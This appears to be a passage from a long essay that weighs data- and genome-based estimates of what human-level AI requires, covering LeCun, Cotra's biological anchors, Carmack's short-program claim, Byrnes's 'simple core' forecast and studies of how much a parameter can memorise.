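Fridman suggested in 2024 that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of video, and text might contain enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that language only approximately represents what people perceive and imagine, and that intelligence needs some grounding in a reality, which could be simulated. This is a serious position with a long history in philosophy, but it concerns the kind of information a mind needs rather than the amount, so it would be just as strong if the optic nerve carried a thousandth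 as much data.

### Children who cannot see

Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, so they offer a test of whether the quantity matters. LeCun addressed this case in a talk in Paris in February 2025, quoted in Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*. He said a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model, "and for blind children, it's touch."

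The reply depends on how much data touch provides, and good estimates are scarce. A rough one in a forum post, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, assumes four million touch receptors at 8 bits a second each, or 4 megabytes a second in total. This is twice LeCun's rate for the optic nerves, but the comparison doesn't support him because it counts touch at the receptors and vision at the nerve. The same post estimates 162.5 megabytes a second for the eye's receptors, about 40 times as much as for touch. Since sighted children also have a sense of touch, a blind child receives only a small fraction of a sighted child's data when both senses are counted at the receptors.

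If intelligence depended on that total, blind children would fall far behind sighted children and never catch up. Some abilities do develop later. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, note that most blind toddlers are slow to build a vocabulary. The 36 they studied said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* reports that blind children often start to use pronouns productively only at around four, and mix up "I" and "you". *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes delays in sharing attention with another person and in passing some tests of understanding other people's minds.

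Blind children's grammar, however, develops much as sighted children's does, including complex sentences. By adulthood, they have caught up even on visual words. Campbell and colleagues cite experiments in which blind and sighted adults gave virtually indistinguishable answers when judging the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind people also associate blue with cold and red with hot, and the contexts in which colour words occur predict both groups' ratings. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, the chair Isaac Newton had held.

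This is strong evidence that general intelligence doesn't require a large quantity of visual data. The evidence about colour words also suggests that language carries a good deal of knowledge about things the learner has never perceived. But a blind child also handles objects, moves around and talks with people who respond. LeCun can still argue that some such contact with the world is necessary, because the evidence from blind children doesn't test that claim.

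A related puzzle is how children learn to talk from so little speech. Frank (2023) estimates that a child in an environment with limited language hears about 100,000 words a month, or roughly five million by the age of four. A language model's twenty trillion training tokens are about four million times as many. Vision doesn't seem to make up the difference, because blind children learn grammar without it. Inborn wiring, the other senses, conversation and a better way of learning remain possible explanations, and the byte counts don't distinguish between them.

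### What text has been enough for

LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. His view had shifted by October 2026, when he said at an event in Seoul that they do very well at programming and mathematics, which he described as tasks with predictable sequences (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). In his view, language had proved easy for machines, but the real world had not. His description of mathematics fits poorly with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came the following month. Alpöge found it with Claude, and its steps had eluded mathematicians since 1859.

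Today's leading models are trained mostly on text, and they have done original mathematics without anything like the sensory experience of a child's first four years. Their makers also train them on images and by reward, so their results don't show what text alone can achieve. Still, if "human-level" refers to intellectual work such as mathematics, LeCun's "never" looks much too strong.

He usually means more than that. His examples are household robots and Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere a person could. Neither existed when he spoke in Seoul. To build them, he wants to use world models, which he defines, according to Brown University (2026), as systems that predict what state the world will be in after a given action. A system could use such predictions to plan.

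The lack of these machines supports his position better than the data comparison does. He often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. At two megabytes a second, the teenager takes in 144 gigabytes in that time, less than a six-hundredth of the text used to train a language model. The teenager can learn from so little because of 17 years of experience and a long evolution, and an engineer can't work out how to reproduce either from the optic nerve's data rate.

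## The genome anchor in the 2020 biological anchors forecast

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and estimated how much computation a developer would need to produce a model that learns about as well as a teenager's brain, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. The draft is more than 200 pages long. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to it, had heard that people working on AI governance were already using its results.

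The forecast compares two quantities. One is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) needed to train such a model, which falls as algorithms improve. The other is the number a developer can buy, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra made six guesses based on biology and gave each a probability of being roughly right:

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
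|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's speed | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's speed and the genome's size | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's speed and the length of a generation | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

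The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. Her best guess was a 50% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2052. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her own median date for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022.

### From 750 million parameters to 3 × 10³³ operations

The genome hypothesis assumes that a transformative model would compute about as much per second as a brain, but have only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Training then costs

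F × H × K·P^α

where the terms are:

1. F is the computation per subjective second, the time in which the model gets through as much as a person does in one second. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and allowed ten times as many for the model, because she expected human designs to be less efficient. So F is 10¹⁶.
2. H is the horizon, which is how long the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. She assumed that it would need an ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills quickly, and that testing for this takes about as long as an animal generation. Her range is one to 32 subjective years. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about five and a half years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds.
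3. P is the number of parameters, 7.5 × 10⁸.
4. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters (α is about 0.8). Her median implies about 1.7 × 10⁹ examples, slightly more than two per parameter.

Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 1.7 × 10⁸ and by 1.7 × 10⁹ gives 3 × 10³³. The number of examples was calculated backwards from Cotra's result. Elsewhere in the report she uses a K of 1,700, which would make both the number of examples and the total about ten times higher. She drew her inputs from wide ranges, so a factor of ten is small for this forecast.

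Each example is a run of five and a half subjective years. One run takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Together the runs last nine billion subjective years, about twice the age of the Earth. At the price Cotra used for 2020, 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, they would cost 3 × 10¹⁶ dollars, or more than 300 years of the world's economic output.

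The total is this large because the genome's size affects only the number of examples. Its small size still lowers the total considerably. The long-horizon neural network hypothesis assumes 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times as many as the genome anchor, and its median is about 30,000 times higher. But the total depends much more on the horizon than on the exact size of the genome. Counting only the tenth of the genome that selection preserves would lower the total by a factor of about six, while shortening the horizon from five and a half years to one hour would lower it by a factor of 48,000.

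Cotra used the genome more carefully than Kurzweil did. He converted its size into a number of lines of code, while she accounted for the compute needed to run the model and to search for it. Her link between the genome's size and the compute needed for the search is the weak point.

### Bytes in a genome and parameters in a network

Cotra used the genome because evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, a far smaller space than all possible large brains. She thought human researchers might be able to do the same.

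But a parameter in an ordinary neural network is the strength of a connection in the finished network, while a byte of the genome is part of a specification that a growing embryo turns into a brain with more than 100,000 synapses per byte. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with 774 million parameters, almost exactly one for each byte of the genome. The stories it wrote often became incoherent. This doesn't refute the genome hypothesis, because GPT-2 performs only about two operations per parameter for each token, while Cotra's imagined model performs about 13 million per parameter every second. To use so few parameters so heavily, Cotra's model would need a decoder that unpacks them into something much larger. The experiments on the genomic bottleneck used small decoders of this kind, but with far less compression than the 400,000-fold this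 comparison requires.

The model would also need to store what it learns during each five-year run. A person stores this in synapses, which the genome doesn't specify individually. Cotra's model would store it in an internal state that changes as the model runs. To match the brain, this state would have to be over 100,000 times as large as the set of parameters. In the networks people usually train, the parameters are larger than the state.

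Cotra saw much of this problem and was "quite skeptical" that researchers could quickly design such a model. A program can in principle do a great deal of computation with few learned parameters, and her example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But people wrote most of Deep Blue by hand, and designers would likewise need to know much more about how a brain-sized network should work before they could cut its parameters so drastically. She argued that if this were easy, researchers would already be doing it to save money. They would have to learn how the genome codes for a brain or invent a substitute that works as well. Even then, ordinary training methods might search such specifications poorly, and the formula for the number of examples would then be too optimistic.

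Ajeya Cotra found another interpretation of the genome anchor more plausible. Developers might train an ordinary large network, mostly on tasks with quick feedback, such as predicting the next word. Only a small core of abilities would need feedback over years, and the genome's size would indicate how large that core could be. This is sensible because almost everything our ancestors gained through selection over many generations had to pass through their genomes, so it fits in 750 megabytes, given the right decoder.

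However, the size of that core does not determine how many examples it takes to learn it. Two of the hypotheses in Cotra's table assume a specification of the same size and differ only in the method of search. The evolution hypothesis estimates that animal brains performed 10⁴¹ operations while natural selection was finding the human genome. The genome hypothesis gives 3 × 10³³, about 30 million times less, because it assumes that a computer could search as efficiently as ordinary neural networks learn.

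Cotra also tested the hypothesis on mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. She considered a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, with a horizon of one hour. Training it in 2020 would have cost a little over $2 million if the number of bytes in the genome determined the cost, compared with about $200 million for an ordinary network of that size. Nobody had produced such a model despite various attempts, which she took as substantial evidence against both interpretations. The evidence is weaker if those attempts used the wrong games or training methods, but it was a fair reason to give the hypothesis only 10%.

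Another way to match the parts fits today's AI better. The genome corresponds to the training code and the choice of architecture, a lifetime of experience to one training run, and the adult's synapses to the trained parameters. The computation required then depends on how many full training runs researchers need to get the design right. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, so a hundred such runs would take about 10²⁶. A hundred is a guess, and one human lifetime may be far too little experience for a neural network, since GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading. Still, this change of analogy lowers the estimate by a factor of 30 million without changing the size of the genome.

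### Whether biology can date or bound the arrival of AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. The first is with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that machines would match human intelligence in about 2010. Yudkowsky thought forecasters could predict that people would eventually build such machines, because brains show that the problem has a solution. But he thought they could almost never get the date of a new technology right until it was about two years away. He argued that the computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a designed system will need, because that depends on methods nobody has invented yet.

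He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, an objection separate from his claim that the method was uninformative. He expected researchers to find a cheaper way to build AI long before anyone could afford the brute-force training whose cost Cotra had estimated.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, because even a poor estimate can serve as a bound if one knows which way it errs. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called the evolution hypothesis very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. If developers are likely to have even as much computation as that hypothesis requires within the century, then transformative AI this century is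 likely too, whatever the right number is.

This bound assumes that a developer who could run 10⁴¹ operations would also know what to search, which Jennifer Lin questioned in an April 2022 review of the report. Evolution had DNA and living cells, in which small changes to the code often produce working animals, some of them cleverer than their parents. Nobody knows how to specify a space of computer programs that contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently. Without one, a vast amount of computation might produce nothing, so evolution's total is not an upper limit on the computation needed.

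Cotra gave about 10% to the possibility that even the evolution hypothesis's estimate is too low. She could imagine defending 25%, but not 50% or more. One of her reasons was that AI had already become good at recognising objects and controlling movement with far less computation than evolution needed for the same skills. This is decent evidence that the space of ordinary networks can be searched for many abilities, but it gives little support to the first interpretation of the genome hypothesis, because that interpretation needs a genome-like space of programs, which nobody has built.

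### The forecast and the training runs since

The blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the dispute in 2022 in *Biological Anchors* and returned to it on 12 February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and with predicting the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. Her largest error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. They improved by about 200% a year, so a given result took a third as much computation as it had the year before.

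Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for transformative AI because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a model that didn't exist yet. Later work found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, than at the frontier. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist pointed out that, by her own account, Cotra had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

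The blog uses John Crox's 2025 comparison, based on Epoch AI data. Computation in the largest training runs was growing 3.6-fold a year. "Effective" computation, which also accounts for better algorithms, was growing 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast had assumed 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. With the corrected growth rates, its median is 2030.

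Developers seldom publish the size of their largest runs, but these rates allow a rough estimate for late 2026. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, and growth of 3.6-fold a year for six years would bring that to about 2 × 10²⁶. OpenAI's count for GPT-3 was three times higher, which would give about 7 × 10²⁶. Both estimates are millions of times smaller than Cotra's figure of 3 × 10³³ for the genome hypothesis. But her figure was for 2020 algorithms, so effective computation is the fairer comparison. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for six years gives between 10²⁹ and 10³⁰ operations, several thousand times less than her figure. Of her six medians, only the one for the lifetime hypothesis is lower than this estimate.

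Models of this generation can already do research mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete about half of a set of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. None of this meets Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which is growth of about 30% a year in the world economy. Her medians could therefore still prove right, but models needed less computation to do research mathematics and a day's software work than most of her hypotheses might suggest.

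The five-year horizon now looks like the least plausible part of the genome calculation. Language models learn first by predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and then by reward on tasks far shorter than an animal generation. Yet they can do work that takes a person a day or more. Cotra had noted that skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones, as one of the ways the horizon might turn out shorter. With a one-hour horizon, the genome formula gives about 6 × 10²⁸ operations, which the largest training runs have passed.

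One hour may still be the wrong value, because METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long its trainers have to wait for feedback, and the two can be very different. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reviews the idea that the compute needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon, and concludes that quantitative predictions are quite hard to get from it. A proper test would be to train several models on the same task, each with a different wait for feedback.

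Yudkowsky's record is mixed. According to the blog, there had been no change of method as large as the one he seemed to expect, and the relation between computation and ability had stayed fairly regular. But he had argued that AI would come before the 2050s either because existing methods succeeded quickly or because someone found better ones, and in the blog's view the first was happening.

Developers also did not limit their networks to one parameter per byte of the genome. GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 for every byte, and developers went on to train larger networks. Dropping the genome hypothesis would hardly have changed the forecast, because its median lies near the middle of Cotra's range. According to the blog, keeping only the hypothesis of a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as all six hypotheses together. When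 effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. Counting just the tenth of the genome that selection preserves, instead of the whole genome, changes the date by about nine months.

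## The claim that general intelligence is a short program

Cotra used the size of the genome to estimate a computing cost that nobody could afford in 2020, while the programmer John Carmack used it to argue that one person could write the code for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system able to learn any intellectual task a human can. Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, and later chief technology officer of the virtual reality company Oculus. In 2022 his new company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million to look for the ideas still needed to build AGI.

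### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

Carmack gave his reasoning in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023):

1. A person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte.
2. The brain's part of that is a small slice, about 40 megabytes, and it isn't tightly coded.
3. The source code of GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding system AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines, not tens of thousands.
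4. The code for AGI will therefore be "a few tens of thousands of lines".

He contrasted this with the Chrome browser, whose 20 to 30 million lines are more than anyone could type in a lifetime.

Carmack's figure of 40 megabytes is reasonable, since it falls between Kurzweil's 25 million bytes and the 78 million bytes in the tenth of the genome that selection preserves. But it doesn't imply tens of thousands of lines of code. At Kurzweil's 25 bytes a line, 40 megabytes is 1.6 million lines, while 30,000 lines is only 750 kilobytes. Loose coding in DNA could explain this fiftyfold gap, but Carmack didn't say how he estimated the looseness. The genome gives him a reason to doubt that AGI needs billions of lines, but his much smaller number comes from the length of existing AI code.

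That code is good evidence that a short program can learn a great deal. It was weaker evidence about AGI, because GPT-3 and AlphaFold could not do most of what Carmack wanted. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *John Carmack*, he bet that fewer than six key insights were missing and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. Insights that short would add very little code, but nobody knew what they were. Carmack expected most of his ideas to fail, and told investors only that he had a "non-negligible chance" of working out some of the important steps.

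He put the chance of AGI showing "signs of life" by 2030 at about 60%. By this he meant something like a toddler that people could teach. That forecast depends on how soon someone finds the insights, and hardly at all on the length of the program.

### The framework underneath

Carmack noted that these short AI programs depend on a big framework. A framework such as PyTorch has millions of lines of code, including routines for doing arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs) and for calculating how training should change each weight. The framework is part of the decoder, as Windows was for the 4-kilobyte film.

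Most of that bulk isn't needed to specify how a model learns. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released llm.c, which includes a program of about a thousand lines of C that trains the language model GPT-2 without PyTorch. The program is very slow because it runs on an ordinary processor. The fast version for GPUs is longer and relies on Nvidia's libraries.

So the framework mainly provides speed and convenience, and Carmack could fairly leave it out when estimating the program's length. It matters more to his claim that one person could do the work, because testing ideas with slow code would take far too long.

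### Code, text and weights in a small language model

Karpathy's earlier program nanoGPT can be used to compare the size of a training script with the size of the model it produces. Its two main files, one for the network and one for training, are about 300 lines each and total about 30 kilobytes. They train a 124-million-parameter copy of the smallest GPT-2 on nine billion tokens of web text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and, according to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, was trained on 300 billion tokens.

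| | Smallest GPT-2, trained with nanoGPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Core code | 30 kilobytes | thousands of lines |
| Training text, at two bytes a token | 18 gigabytes | 600 gigabytes |
| Weights | 500 megabytes, at four bytes each | 350 gigabytes, at two bytes each |

For the smaller model, the text is 600,000 times as large as the code, and the weights are about 17,000 times as large. Let s be the script, d the text, r the random seed and w the finished weights. Then

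K(w) ≤ K(s) + K(d) + K(r) + a small term

A program that contains the script, the text and the seed can print the weights by running the training. The seed is a number from which the computer generates all 124 million random starting weights. In nanoGPT it is 1337, so the starting weights add only a few bytes to the program. The small term covers the decoder, which here includes Python and PyTorch. The computer must also repeat every rounding step exactly, which GPUs don't do by default.

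This bound turns out to be useless for GPT-2, because the text is so large. A program that stores the weights and prints them takes 500 megabytes, much less than the 18 gigabytes of text. The conditional version is more informative:

K(w|d) ≤ K(s) + K(r) + a small term

The right-hand side is about 10 kilobytes after compression, plus the decoder, so anyone who already has the text needs very little more to specify the weights. Nearly all of the model's knowledge came from the text, so the 10 kilobytes don't measure how much knowledge the model contains. The same bound would hold if the text were random tokens, even though the model would then be useless.

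The training takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is four days on eight data-centre GPUs or roughly 70 years on a processor that performs 100 billion operations a second. Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, so the training time adds only 68 bits, compared with about a million for the program that lists proofs. A training script is therefore a short program that is practical to run, and it supports Carmack's claim much better than the genome does.

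The length of the script is still a poor guide to what the model can do. GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2. Compared with the smallest GPT-2, it has 96 layers instead of 12, each layer is 12,288 wide instead of 768, and there are a few other changes. These are mostly edits to a few numbers in the code, but they produced a far more capable model and increased the training computation about a thousandfold.

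### How many bits a parameter stores

A parameter takes up 16 or 32 bits on disk but holds much less usable information. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured this by training models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits memorised is the length of the strings minus their length when compressed using the trained model.

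Morris and colleagues trained models of different sizes on more and more random data until the total each memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with between half a million and 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised this limit only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. An earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models trained on facts about invented people stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact a thousand times, and about 1 bit after a hundred times.

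The smallest GPT-2 can memorise about 56 megabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its training text takes up several gigabytes even when the model compresses it as well as it can, so the model can't have memorised most of it and has to rely on recurring patterns. Morris and colleagues found that when ordinary training text outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to generalise.

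The 3.6 bits measure how much a model can memorise, which is different from the Kolmogorov complexity of its weights. Weights can contain random details that have no effect on what the model does. The figure also doesn't measure whether what the model stores is worth knowing, since random strings can use up all of its capacity.

### Byrnes's simple core

Language models already have short training scripts, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks these are the wrong kind of short program. In *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* (2025), he argues that the brain uses a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

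His main example is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as a single learning algorithm that starts from random connections and is repeated about 100 million times with small variations. For readers who doubt this, he argues from the genome, which has room for only a small design and also has to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body. That design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and it was enough for humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

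From this he draws much stronger conclusions than Carmack did:

| | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Arrival of the new kind of AI | probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Hardware to train it from scratch | about one gaming GPU |
| Computation for training | a thousandth of what GPT-4 took, so about 2 × 10²² operations |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
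| Time for that last step | 0 to 2 years |

Byrnes offers the dates loosely and says that nobody knows. His numbers for hardware and training time are roughly consistent. He expects researchers to use something like ten of Nvidia's H100 chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, ten chips would need 23 days for 2 × 10²² operations.

None of these numbers follows from the size of the genome. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the computation the brain uses is a good upper bound on what AGI needs. The argument is sound for someone who knows the brain's algorithm and can run it efficiently on a chip, but nobody knows the algorithm yet. Cotra's estimate of 10²⁴ operations for 32 years of life is about 50 times Byrnes's figure, so his figure also depends on the brain doing less useful computation than she thought, or on a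 person needing less of it.

A commenter raised the problem of memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each one corresponds to a one-byte parameter, the model takes up 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming GPU holds. But people may remember far less than their synapses could store. Smith estimated that a person's memory holds between 10 billion and 10 trillion bits. A GPU with 32 gigabytes can train about two billion parameters with the usual methods, which need about 16 bytes for each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise about 7 billion bits, somewhat less than Smith's lowest figure. Byrnes's single GPU would therefore be enough only if a person's memory is near the bottom of Smith's range, or if the new algorithm stores information more efficiently.

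### Cells, rockets and the cortex

Another commenter objected that parts of the brain's algorithm may lie outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell or the womb. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies this machinery, so it adds nothing to the count. He also thinks that the chemical marks on DNA carry much less design information than the DNA itself. Both points fit the estimates for the egg and for epigenetic marks, which came to a few megabytes at most. Neither point shows how long a program would have to be to imitate what the machinery does, and neither does Kurzweil's answer about ribosomes and enzymes.

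Byrnes doesn't rely heavily on the genome, however, and he doesn't expect anyone to build AGI by reading it. He considers two other arguments stronger.

One of Byrnes's arguments for this claim is that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed where humans evolved. A learning algorithm that can do this can't depend on inborn knowledge of rockets. It must use very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. Byrnes doesn't see how an algorithm based on so few assumptions could be very complicated.

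This is a better argument than counting DNA letters, because it concerns how the algorithm works. It also explains why engineers could leave out much of the brain, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting, an example Byrnes gives. But an algorithm can be general and still have many parts. Evolution could have added dozens of improvements that each help with learning almost anything. People also learn rocket engineering from books and teachers, which humanity took a very long time to produce.

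Language models learn mathematics and programming with short training scripts that contain no theorems, so the ability to learn subjects that evolution never prepared anyone for doesn't require a long program. This supports Byrnes's reasoning, but it is also awkward for him because that ability may not require an undiscovered program.

Byrnes's other argument is that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, although different parts of it handle sight, sound, movement and language. Nielsen describes the best-known experiment on this, in which a team led by Mriganka Sur reported in 2000 that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Groups of neurons there formed an orderly map of visual directions, although a messier one than usual, and the ferrets could learn to tell apart flashes of light in different directions.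 This suggests that both areas learn in a similar way. Nielsen warns that the tests measured only very crude aspects of vision.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held the opposite view, that intelligence comes from hundreds of brain regions with different structures and "the trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen replies that different structures can still arise from common principles, as the orbits of comets and planets both follow from gravity. One of Byrnes's commenters accepted that the cortex is simple but thought that language models already do roughly what it does, and that what they lack is in the older regions beneath it. The uniformity of the cortex can't settle this disagreement, because it supports a simple cortical algorithm whether or not engineers have already found a good substitute.

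### From a short idea to a working system

The most direct criticism is that a simple core may take a long time to develop. One commenter wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but that developing them took many years of research. The commenter expected the same of any new method. Early versions would need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a brain, and large companies would run them on large clusters well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

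Another commenter reasoned from evolution, which can only keep changes that help at the time. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful before the next appeared. Researchers who found a few of them would have a weaker but working system and still have to find the rest. The genome has room for 20 innovations. The reply was that researchers needn't follow evolution's order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers first developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked.

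Byrnes answers that he isn't predicting how long the early work will take. Until the new method can do something language models can't, few people will pay attention to it, and by then most of the components will be in place. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess. Getting such a program to the level of a good human player was hard, but making it superhuman took little further work. The commenter who described the 30-page guide estimated from a related program that this last step took 30 to 300 times as much computation. Someone who starts with one GPU and can rent thousands might therefore have a short wait, but the smallest groups couldn't afford that much computation.

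The history of language models gives some evidence about how many ideas progress takes. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects three estimates, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If this came from hundreds of small improvements, a new method would probably need hundreds too. But when Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold efficiency gain, of an estimated 22,000-fold total between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that the other innovations in the literature add less than another factor of ten.

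Most of the missing gain came from innovations that help more as models get larger, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same MIT FutureTech group. The main one is the transformer, the network design that almost all language models now use. This partly supports Carmack and Byrnes, because a few ideas seem to matter far more than the rest. But it also suggests that a researcher with one GPU could test such an idea and see hardly any benefit. Byrnes argues that the dependence on data and computation is specific to language models and wouldn't apply to brain-like AI. He could be right, but no brain-like AI exists to test this on.

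Part of Byrnes's case has aged badly. In 2025 he wrote that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text and therefore have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an unsolved problem that might have an elegant answer. The following year Alpöge and Claude proved it, going well beyond existing knowledge. Byrnes's own test for AGI is different and in some ways harder, since it requires an AI to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He was right that the length of a proof doesn't show how hard it is to find, and the same applies to his simple core.

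### Who could build it

Carmack and Byrnes both expect short code, but they disagree about who could use it. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence once the method is known, so he concludes that tracking giant data centres would help only slightly. Carmack told Fridman that the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive and could be stolen, but that the thief would still have to build the right data centre and put together the right life experience to teach the system. He expected early AGI to need thousands of GPUs, which was one reason he rejected a sudden takeover. The length of the code can't settle their disagreement, because it is about computation and data.

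For language models, Carmack's description is more accurate. Anyone can download nanoGPT, and training the smallest GPT-2 with it takes four days on eight GPUs, which cost roughly a thousand dollars to rent. Training a large model costs millions. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, compared with 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Better algorithms greatly reduced the computation DeepSeek needed, but the most important of them work best at large scale.

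DeepSeek priced that run at $5.6 million, a figure that it said excluded earlier research and experiments. These can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a minority going to the final training of models it released. Experiments account for much of the cost of finding a short script that works. For example, the line that sets the learning rate takes a few bytes, but finding a good value may take hundreds of trial runs.

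A thief might do better to take the weights than the code. GPT-3's weights would fit on a portable drive and already contain what the model learned from its training text, so the thief would avoid the cost of training and need only enough hardware to run the model.

By late 2026, AI had made code much easier to write. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Carmack's test of whether one person could write the program is therefore much weaker. Alpöge and Claude's original proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, nearly the length of Chrome, which Carmack thought was too long for anyone to type out.

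Carmack has since changed his mind about simulation. In 2022 he preferred simulated worlds and said that researchers who insisted on giving AI a physical body were severely hampering themselves. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a talk in which he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He now argued that simulations which wait for the AI to act had made research too comfortable. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has left Keen. Sutton's new lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

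## The argument that reinforcement learning delivers too few bits

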